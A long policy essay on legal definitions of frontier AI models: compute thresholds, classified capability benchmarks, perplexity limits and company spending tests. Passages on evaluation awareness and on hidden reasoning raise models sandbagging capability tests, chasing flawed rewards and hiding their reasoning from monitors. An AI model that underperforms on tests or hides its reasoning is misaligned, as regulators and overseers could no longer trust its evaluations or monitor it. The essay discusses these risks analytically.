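Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Supreme Court named the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), but an earlier tobacco case is more useful here because it concerned a definition. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration decided that nicotine was a "drug" and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it. This reading fitted the statute's words fairly well, but the Court rejected it in 2000, by five votes to four, because Congress had passed tobacco laws for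 decades on the assumption that the agency had no power to regulate tobacco.

In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power over cigarettes, a few other products, and any other tobacco product that the agency "deems" covered by regulation. The agency used that clause to add electronic cigarettes in 2016, and the Fifth Circuit upheld the delegation in 2020. Some manufacturers then switched to synthetic nicotine, which does not come from tobacco and so fell outside the definition of a tobacco product. The agency could add products that met the definition but could not change the definition itself, so Congress had to amend it in 2022.

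An express power to lower a compute threshold would satisfy the major questions doctrine for most changes. A court might still doubt that Congress meant to allow a drop from 10^26 to 10^23 operations, because the law would then cover a very different industry. The doctrine is a greater problem when officials stretch an old statute, as critics said Commerce Secretary Lutnick did when he used export law to control foreign use of Anthropic's models.

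Procedure also slows agencies down. The FRONTIER Act requires notice and comment for every rule, even in an emergency, when an agency can normally skip that step for good cause. Suppose hardware becomes much cheaper just after a review. If the Under Secretary waits two years for the next review, takes a year to write the rule and then allows the 180 days, the new threshold takes effect three and a half years after the price drop. Companies can also sue over the new threshold, and a judge will set aside a change that the agency has not adequately explained. *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024) lets a company sue within six years of the date a rule first harms it, so a developer founded in 2035 could still challenge a threshold set in 2028.

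State constitutions and courts govern state agencies, so these federal doctrines did not require California to remove the Attorney General's power from SB 53.

### Whether agencies should move the threshold

The main argument for letting agencies change statutory definitions is speed, since no legislature revisits a definition every year. But agencies are not always fast. The Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its test for AI chips quickly because export rules are exempt from notice and comment, while the Treasury took 30 years to define internal-use software.

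Opponents worry that the threshold could come to cover many more companies. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, the journalist Hashim (2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft set a compute threshold of 10^25 operations. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

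Sacks has a point about the trend. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and if the price of computing keeps halving every 2.1 years, the same run will cost less than $2 million in 2028. Many start-ups could afford that. This is a reason to let somebody raise the threshold as costs fall, or to exempt small companies, but not to start with a threshold that already misses some of the best models.

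Others would rather leave the technical judgments to private bodies. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, said in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases that, for AI rules, "freezing them in place won't work". Freedman prefers a market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Verifiers can update their tests as models change, without waiting for a new rule. The law still has to specify which developers must hire a verifier, and the July FRONTIER Act does that with the compute threshold and financial conditions.

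If legislators give no agency the power to update a definition, the result may be improvised regulation, such as the June letter to Anthropic. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) argues that Congress should create an expert agency. It cites the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who describe the executive's informal deals with AI companies as less transparent, accountable and stable than statutes or ordinary rules.

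Letting an agency change a definition can also make it unstable. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the 2025 export rule by press release, and a president who dislikes a threshold could appoint an official to raise it so high that nothing meets it. This would be easy under the July FRONTIER Act, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and the Act only allows the threshold to be raised.

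Congress could reduce both dangers by letting the agency move the threshold either way within a fixed range, say from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A company training with 10^23 would know that only Congress could bring it under the statute, and the agency could not exempt a run of 10^28. The range would also help the agency in court, because it would show how far Congress meant to let it move the threshold. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, though, a capability that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need fewer than 10^24 within three years, so Congress would soon have to revisit the range.

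## Defining frontier models by measured capability

If lawmakers defined frontier models by what the models can do, they could stop revising the definition to keep up with algorithmic efficiency. Suppose a statute covered any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help. It would still cover a model trained to do this with a hundredth of the usual compute, or one that acquired the ability through distillation from a competitor's model, and no court would have to decide which operations count as training. The definition also would not need to change when someone releases a better model, because it is based on a specific danger.

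In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues began by defining frontier models by their dangerous abilities, then turned to compute because nobody can test a model before it exists. In June 2026, the US government returned to abilities, with a definition based on a test.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an early draft would have made government review of new models mandatory. A draft that Trump abandoned in May included a request for 90 days' access.

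The final text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participation by developers is voluntary. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

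Read literally, the executive order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult several other officials, determine the threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, interprets the order as also giving the director the final decision on each model. The two readings differ little in practice, since only people who know a secret threshold can apply it.

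The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define a covered frontier model, so outsiders can't tell whether the definition uses a fixed score or a comparison with the best models of the day. They do know that it concerns hacking, so a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

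### What the government has released

The deadline was 1 August. Two days later, a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that companies would meet to discuss it, but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, while the framework itself was unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

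Later that month, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still not public on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and then sued for them. On 30 October the government replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. The index that officials had to supply lists a seven-page Word document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information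 on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite a September agreement with the nonprofit. One exemption that officials cited for the framework document protects classified information, which seems to conflict with the August report that the framework was unclassified.

### Secrecy, predictability and appeal

Trump did not explain in the order why the benchmark is classified. His stated aims, to avoid "overly burdensome regulation" and to work with companies on security, explain only why the framework is voluntary.

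Hickok, who opposes the arrangement, gives the most obvious reason for classifying the benchmark, which is that a public one would let adversaries work out which exploits the government can and can't detect. Secrecy would also make it harder for developers to train a model on the questions. IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models* quotes Chris Lehane of OpenAI, who welcomed the order on related grounds. He wrote that the government sees threats that companies don't, and has access to classified systems that they lack.

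These are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but weaker reasons to keep the threshold secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) notes that export rules published encryption key lengths and computer speeds for decades while the government kept its assessment methods classified. She proposes the same split for AI models, with a public screen based on computing or capability followed by secret tests.

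The comparison is slightly too simple, because an exporter could work out a key length or a computer's speed unaided. A developer could not tell whether its model would score 70 on an exam that nobody had seen. Officials would also have to describe the ability being tested, such as completing a simulated attack on a 50-machine network without human help. A company could then build its own version of the test and get a fair idea of whether its model would pass.

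A developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no procedure for appealing. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. American judges normally review only agency decisions that have legal consequences, and a designation under a voluntary framework formally has none. A defender of the order could reply that there is nothing to appeal, since a company can decline to take part and the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing. The Congressional Research Service sees the freedom to decline as a possible gap in coverage.

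De Mooy doubts that the freedom is real. She thinks the companies probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying, having just seen the June export directive take Anthropic's models offline. Tom's Hardware reports that Juan Londoño, a Cato Institute analyst, warned of "potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration.

Secrecy also hides changes to the definition. When presidents raised the speed threshold for computers, exporters could read the new figure, and Congress's auditors could criticize the reasons. The NSA's director can change this threshold without publishing anything, so it is easier to keep up to date than any compute threshold in a statute, but nobody outside the government can find out whether anyone has updated it.

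### Benchmarks that run out

Any capability threshold, secret or public, depends on a test. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for years the standard measure of a language model's knowledge. Understanding AI follows its scores:

| Model | MMLU score |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32.4% (guessing gives 25%) |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4, 2023 | 86.4% |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | 90.2% |

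About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 per cent, and companies have stopped reporting the results. Harder tests can also go out of date quickly. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which existing models scored 2 per cent. A month later, OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2 per cent (Pillay 2024, *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up*).

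Saturation damages a relative definition more than an absolute one. If a score of 80 per cent really did indicate a danger, a model with 92 per cent would still be over the threshold, even if the test could no longer rank the best models. A relative definition fails completely once every leading model scores 92, because the test can't show which are the most advanced. An absolute definition also fails if officials want to raise the threshold above the test's ceiling.

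The usual remedy is to combine many tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts the results of many benchmarks on one scale, using the method of Ho and colleagues. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare pupils who sat different papers. In its basic form,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark and a is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A computer fits all the values at once. Because easy and hard benchmarks share a scale, a model needs to have taken only some of them, as hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, explains.

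The formula also shows what saturation looks like. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the index, and the benchmark is invented, with D = 150 and a = 0.1:

| Model | Capability | Expected score on the invented benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 127 | 9% |
| o3 | 149 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 179.4 | 95% |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 186.3 | 97% |

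On this benchmark the last two models are almost indistinguishable. Somebody has to add a harder one before the index can separate them reliably.

This keeps the index useful for research over time but makes it awkward to use in law. Whoever runs it has to keep adding benchmarks, and each refit can shift the scores of models that have not changed. Anthropic has its own version, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's public ones (hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*). A statute that set a threshold of 150 "on the Epoch Capabilities Index" would let a private research group change which models met it, much as Congress once let AT&T's price list determine which telephone calls were taxable.

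### How much compute the test allows

A score also depends on how long the tester lets the model work. In *More compute, more capability*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the same models larger and larger budgets of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. About 8 per cent of its cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve, and some took up to 50 million. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

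AISI also estimates time horizons. A model's 80 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, increasing the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million raised the horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 to 14 hours.

If a law covered any model with a horizon of at least 8 hours on such tasks, the best models would fall below the threshold on the smaller budget and well above it on the larger one. The law would therefore have to specify the budget, which would put a compute figure back in the definition.

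That figure would need to rise over time because newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones do, and because attackers can afford larger budgets as the price per token falls. Drafters could instead set the budget as a sum of money, such as $10,000. SB 1047 also used a dollar figure in its definition, but there cheaper computing would have gradually removed models from the definition. Here it would bring more models in, which is the right direction if the law is aimed at a fixed danger.

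More compute doesn't improve results on every kind of task. On a set of medical questions, every model's scores levelled off within its usual budget, probably because a model can't check a medical answer the way it can check whether a program runs. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the test suite. A legal test made up of a few tasks could therefore cover an older model and miss its stronger successor.

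### Models that recognise tests, and results that come late

Some AI models now show signs of detecting when they are being tested. This is a risk for a law that defines frontier models by measured capability, because a model, or the company training it, could learn to do worse on the tests. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 had the lowest score for misbehaviour among four recent Anthropic models on an automated audit, but the highest score for awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan therefore called the result preliminary. This evidence is about good behaviour, and a model that behaves well under observation isn't necessarily hiding an ability to hack. But if testers can't rule out that a model behaves better because it is being tested, they have little reason to be confident that it isn't underperforming on capability tests.

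Timing is a more certain problem, because officials can't test a model before it exists. Executive Order 14409 partly allows for this by letting developers ask about models still under development. But the 30 days of access come before a release to partners, and companies use their best models internally long before that. In November 2026 Anthropic was using an unreleased model that scored 186.3 on its internal index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, the best model it had released. A test before release therefore comes too late if the danger is a model that helps build its successor.

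### Keeping the test current

A capability definition thus has several parts that go out of date:

| Part | What makes it out of date | Result if nobody updates it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Developers train on them, or the best models answer nearly all of them | Scores stop showing real ability |
| Token budget | Tokens get cheaper and models use them better | The law misses dangerous models |
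| Pass mark for hacking | Defenders fix the kinds of flaw that the tasks involve | The law covers models that can no longer do much harm |

Trump's order acknowledges that the benchmark will need updating, since it requires agencies to "develop and maintain" it. The legal wording that names the danger can stay the same for decades, like the tax code's definition of software, but the test behind it will probably need replacing more often than a compute threshold needs changing. This is still an improvement for anyone who doubts that legislatures can act in time, provided that a competent body updates the test.

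The United States has two agencies that could measure models' capabilities. The NSA has the expertise but publishes nothing. The civilian agency is the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, since renamed CAISSI. It has no permanent head and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. It has also stopped publishing its reports on models, and two former officials said that a White House office had recently asked its staff to report there informally. The administration asked American developers not to give Britain's institute early access to their models, but withdrew the request in October (The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*).

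The science of testing is short of resources too. The foundation Open Philanthropy argued in a call for research proposals that capability evaluations were not on track for the role policymakers expected of them. The evaluator METR reported in November 2026 that abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

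### Perplexity

Two days later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that should not saturate in the same way. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* suggests judging a model at the end of pretraining by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts the next token of unseen text. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code.

At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give 0. Assuming natural logarithms, the usual convention, each figure converts into a typical probability for the right token:

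| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Small changes in this number have accompanied large changes in what models can do. At about 0.99 a model could hold a conversation, and at about 0.76 one began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which level, which is his main reason for wanting a limit. Regulators can test only for dangers they have thought of, but a fall in perplexity gives some warning of the others. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins.

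He proposed that developers agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and cross them only after reaching a concrete milestone in their ability to monitor AI. One example of such a milestone was a successor to the current practice of reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Defining frontier models by perplexity would fix one of the main faults of defining them by training compute. A more efficient pretraining method lowers the loss, so a developer that trained a better base model with the same number of operations would move closer to the perplexity limit. For this reason, a METR researcher who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, called perplexity "directionally much better than just compute", according to thezvi.

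Comparing losses across companies is harder because they use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Anthropic's published losses fall from 0.313 for Claude 1 in 2023 to 0.225. If a statute set a limit of 0.70 without specifying the text and the unit, even Claude 1 would have been past it. Anthropic cautions that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared (Faisal 2026, in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

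Microsoft showed that comparison is possible when companies cooperate. With OpenAI's permission, it ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test text, using the same method of splitting tokens, and scored 0.819. A regulator could do something similar with an official test text, kept secret so that no one trained on it. That text would still become outdated. Pachocki concedes that predicting code was a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI had trained them on, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable loss. As models approach it, progress will look slower on this measure while each small gain means more.

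### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, answered on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and setting out three drawbacks of a limit based on loss. The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning, the stage that set o1 and o3 apart from GPT-4o. Adding GPT-4.5 to those three, with scores from Anthropic's internal index, shows what a limit would do:

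| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but let through o3, a much more capable model. According to 机器之心, METR found that since early 2026 OpenAI's loss has been falling roughly 4 to 10 times as fast as before, without a matching acceleration in the capability index.

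Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily manipulate the measured loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of their data diverge from the test's. These changes would raise the loss, but the finished model would be just as good after reinforcement learning. Customers pay for capability, not low loss, so a company that wanted a low capability score would have to sell a worse product or lie.

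That argument holds for general ability but is less convincing for a law aimed at hacking, because most customers would never notice if a model wrote exploits badly. A company could train a model to fail tests of this skill and lose few sales.

The last objection is that if developers can't improve pretraining, they will apply far more reinforcement learning to smaller base models, which Kaplan considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a mistake in the rewards of even one can teach a model to chase scores. On Anthropic's audit, where lower is better, misbehaviour scores fell as the base model got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and Fable's awareness of being tested weakens that evidence further.

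Pachocki fears the opposite, because a stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which would deprive human monitors of their best evidence. Kaplan accepts that this is happening, and reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. He replies that the models used as monitors will improve as well.

Pachocki and Kaplan disagree less than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had already listed perplexity's omission of later training stages as a weakness, and he never proposed using perplexity alone. They hardly disagree about compute. Kaplan thinks that total training compute is a much less informative measure of a model than its loss, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a training run.

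### Several measures at once

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the capability index after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI speeds up AI research and how much humans still take part in it. IT之家 reports that he also wants outside evaluators inside the companies and a pause before a new model starts to help with research.

He offers this as a way for companies to pace themselves. A legislature that wanted to turn it into a definition would have to decide how the measures combine. Take an invented rule with two thresholds, a loss of 0.89 or lower and an index score of 140 or higher:

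| Model | Loss test | Index test | Covered if either is enough | Covered if the law requires both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fails | Fails | No | No |
| GPT-4.5 | Meets | Fails | Yes | No |
| o1 | Fails | Meets | Yes | No |
| o3 | Fails | Meets | Yes | No |

If a law covers models that meet either test, a company can't escape by gaming only one, but the law also covers every model that either test wrongly flags. A law that required both would have covered none of these four models, including the strongest. SB 1047 required models to meet both its compute and cost conditions.

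The EU uses a third method when the Commission designates a model under Annex XIII. Officials weigh a list of criteria case by case, so they can handle conflicting measures and give less weight to an outdated one without waiting for an amendment. But a company can't tell from the list whether its model will be designated.

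## Defining the developer instead of the model

Some lawmakers and scholars would first decide which companies to regulate and then apply the law to whatever those companies build, because a company knows how much it earns and spends but may not know whether its model will pass a secret test or meet an official's list of criteria. Lawyers call this entity-based regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published in July by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues for it. Ball wrote the paper before joining the White House's science and technology office.

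### Drugs and banks

American law regulates medicines product by product. A drug takes years to develop, and once a pill has shipped, nothing its maker does can normally make it more dangerous. Financial products, by contrast, change all the time, and a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe one risky overnight. Regulators therefore supervise the whole bank, often with stricter rules for larger banks, and they treat many insurers similarly.

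Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks. Companies keep altering their models and connecting them to other software, and a model in wide use stays safe only if somebody keeps watching for new attacks on it. Some dangers have little to do with any one model. A spy might steal a training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor safety. A company might also own a very capable model that contains no secret information about biological weapons and a much weaker one that does. A regulator examining each model separately could miss what they can do together.

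The comparison is a good one, but banking law also shows that companies can change their business to fall outside a definition of a company. From 1970, federal law on supervising the owners of banks defined a bank as an institution that both took deposits payable on demand and made commercial loans. Firms that wanted to own a bank without being supervised bought one and ended one of those two activities. The Federal Reserve tried to widen the definitions of both activities, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that only Congress could do so, and Congress rewrote the definition of a bank the next year.

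Banks need a charter to operate, so regulators know who they are. Representative Pramila Jayapal proposed a similar system for AI companies in October 2026. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new federal authority. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), the proposal does not define "AI company".

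### What would bring a company under the law

Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would make a company a "covered frontier developer" if it spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must be on advanced models trained on extensive and diverse data, and must aim at something like the range and adaptability of human thinking. Legislators could choose another amount, or count only spending on computing.

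They also describe a halfway version, in which a company would come under the law once it had trained a single model with 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing, and the duties would then cover all its risky activities.

Measuring a company's spending avoids some of the arguments about measuring training compute. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and it is unclear whether a compute total should include the repeated computation. The company pays for that computation either way, so a spending total includes it. A law that defines the developer also doesn't have to specify when a modified model becomes a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on what it has found in any of its models, and also whenever it makes a major decision, instead of reporting on each release.

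Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a definition based on companies to need updating much less often, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Caputo (2025) explains that compute thresholds once identified those companies too, because progress came from ever larger pretraining runs that regulators could track.

### Revenue thresholds

SB 53 combines a model threshold with a company threshold. Every developer that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), only "large frontier developers" must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A frontier developer is large if its revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Broadband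 Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a Utah bill used the same two figures but did not pass the state senate.

The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act also reserved its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies the draft would have covered.

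Revenue is a reasonable proxy for whether a company can afford lawyers and auditors. The venture-capital firm a16z prefers it to compute and training-cost thresholds, which it says fail to separate start-ups from larger developers. But revenue is a very poor guide to what a company is building, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors and train models for years before it sells anything. In 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion, although it had no product on sale. The June draft required $50 million in revenue even for the basic category, so a laboratory like this would have been exempt whatever it trained.

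### The FRONTIER Act's spending test

In the July FRONTIER Act, the sponsors removed the revenue condition from the lowest tier and added a spending condition to the upper two. Affiliates' revenue and spending count towards a company's totals, and the company must check its position on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
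| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Reports on new models and on incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a published safety framework, a yearly audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

The U.S. House of Representatives bill calls the spending "AI-related development expenditures". The term covers amounts "attributable to" developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized". Accountants expense a cost when they subtract it from profit at once, and capitalise it when they spread it over several years.

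Recent changes in tax law show why the drafters added those words. Suppose a company pays its American programmers $400 million a year for three years, or $1.2 billion in all. Under the tax rules that applied from 2022, it could have deducted only $360 million of that by the end of the third year. Under the 2025 rules, it can deduct the full amount. A threshold of $1 billion in tax deductions would therefore cover this company under the 2025 rules but not under the earlier ones, even though its spending and work were the same.

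The upper tiers still require revenue as well as spending. The three invented companies below have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

| Company | SB 53 | June draft | July FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no sales and $3 billion of AI spending in three years | Frontier developer | Not covered | Frontier developer |
| Start-up with sales of $60 million a year and $2 billion of AI spending in three years | Frontier developer | Frontier developer | Large |
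| Retailer with sales of $20 billion a year and $400 million of AI spending in three years | Large | Large | Frontier developer |

The spending test classifies the start-up and the retailer better than a revenue test does. But the laboratory with no sales stays in the lowest tier, with no duty to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor, even if it spends $30 billion. Congress could fix this by letting spending alone qualify a company for the upper tiers.

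### A strong model below the threshold

Another hypothetical company earns $2 billion a year and spends $1.5 billion of it on AI research. It uses 6×10^25 operations to train a model that equals the best in the world.

| Definition | Is the company covered? |
|---|---|
| Model only: more than 10^26 operations | No |
| Company only: more than $1 billion a year on AI research | Yes |
| Both conditions, as in the upper tiers of SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | No |
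| Either condition | Yes |

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover a company only if it has passed 10^26 operations. The financial conditions then decide how many duties it has. So whether the FRONTIER Act covers a developer still depends on its model, although the sponsors describe the Act's duties as depending on the developer's size.

If the company had also trained an older, weaker model with 2×10^26 operations the year before, it would be a large frontier developer under both laws. But the FRONTIER Act requires a developer's safety framework to apply to "each frontier model", so the company could leave out its newer, better model. Anthropic may be in a similar position, since most but apparently not all of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's halfway version, the older model would be enough for the law to cover how the company handles both models.

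A spending condition could also make it easier to pass a law with a lower compute threshold. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., David Sacks attacked Anthropic's draft bill for its threshold of 10^25 operations, but added that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". A law that applied only to developers that reached both 10^25 operations and $1 billion in yearly AI spending would exempt start-ups and still cover the company in the example.

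### Small companies with dangerous models

Spending and compute thresholds will both miss a start-up that builds a dangerous model for $20 million. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million in computing today will cost about $3 million in two years, even if chips get no cheaper.

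Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this objection. If only a manageable number of smaller firms had such models, legislators could write a second company definition for them. If the abilities spread further, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think such limits would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international coordination. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure. They also argue that even if the abilities spread, the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most powerful models would bring new risks.

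That is a good reply if the purpose of the law is to learn about new dangers as they appear, as Ball and Ramakrishnan believe. It doesn't help a legislature that wants to stop a particular danger, such as AI assistance with biological weapons, from spreading. The company definition deliberately excludes small firms, so it won't cover that danger once those firms can afford to build a model that poses it.

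### Spin-offs and free models

A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic. The doctrine of veil piercing lets a judge treat a company and its owner as one, and banking law has tests for companies under common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that few firms can plausibly claim to be at the frontier, so an attempt to hide such a firm would be fairly obvious.

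The FRONTIER Act counts affiliates for this reason, but its definition mentions only control "through an intermediary", whereas such definitions normally cover direct control too. Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. A court would probably reject that reading, and Congress could easily fix the wording.

A revenue threshold can miss developers that publish their weights for free, because they may have few sales. SB 53 partly avoids this by counting all of a company's revenue, whatever it sells. Meta's advertising revenue would have put it far above the $500 million threshold in the years when it gave away its Llama models, but an independent laboratory that published its weights and lived on investors' money would not reach it. Once anyone can download the weights, the people who modify the model may spend too little to fall under any company definition,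 so the only developer with duties may be one that no longer controls the model.

### What counts as AI spending

Accounting treatment won't matter under the FRONTIER Act, but companies and officials can still disagree about which costs are "attributable to" AI development. Suppose a company pays $3 billion for a data centre that it uses both to train models and to answer customers' questions. Development costs would be $900 million if the company attributes 30 per cent of the total to development, and $1.05 billion if it attributes 35 per cent. The company would measure the split itself, knowing that the lower share would keep it below the $1 billion threshold.

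The bill counts spending when a company pays or incurs it. A company that buys $1.2 billion of chips in January 2027 and otherwise spends $100 million a year would drop out of the large tier in early 2030, while still training models on those chips. A competitor that rented the same computing power for $400 million a year would stay in that tier.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers can hide much of their development from oversight if they are allowed to count only the final training run or leave out abandoned branches of the work. It recommends counting data preparation and the training of any teacher models used for distillation, but not freely available resources. The FRONTIER Act's wording is broad enough to include most of this work, because failed experiments are still part of development.

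The bill's rulemaking section lets the Under Secretary raise the amounts but does not expressly let the official define which costs count. After *Loper Bright*, judges would decide that for themselves. The Treasury's 30 years of work on internal-use software suggest how long such questions can stay open. For most companies, though, a rough answer is enough to determine the tier. A developer that spends $8 billion in three years, for example, is in the large tier under any sensible method.

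### What still drifts

Dollar thresholds go out of date too. At 3 per cent inflation, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys now. Industry growth matters more than inflation. A company that spends $150 million on AI this year and doubles its spending annually will pass $1 billion in three years, perhaps without getting any closer to the leaders.

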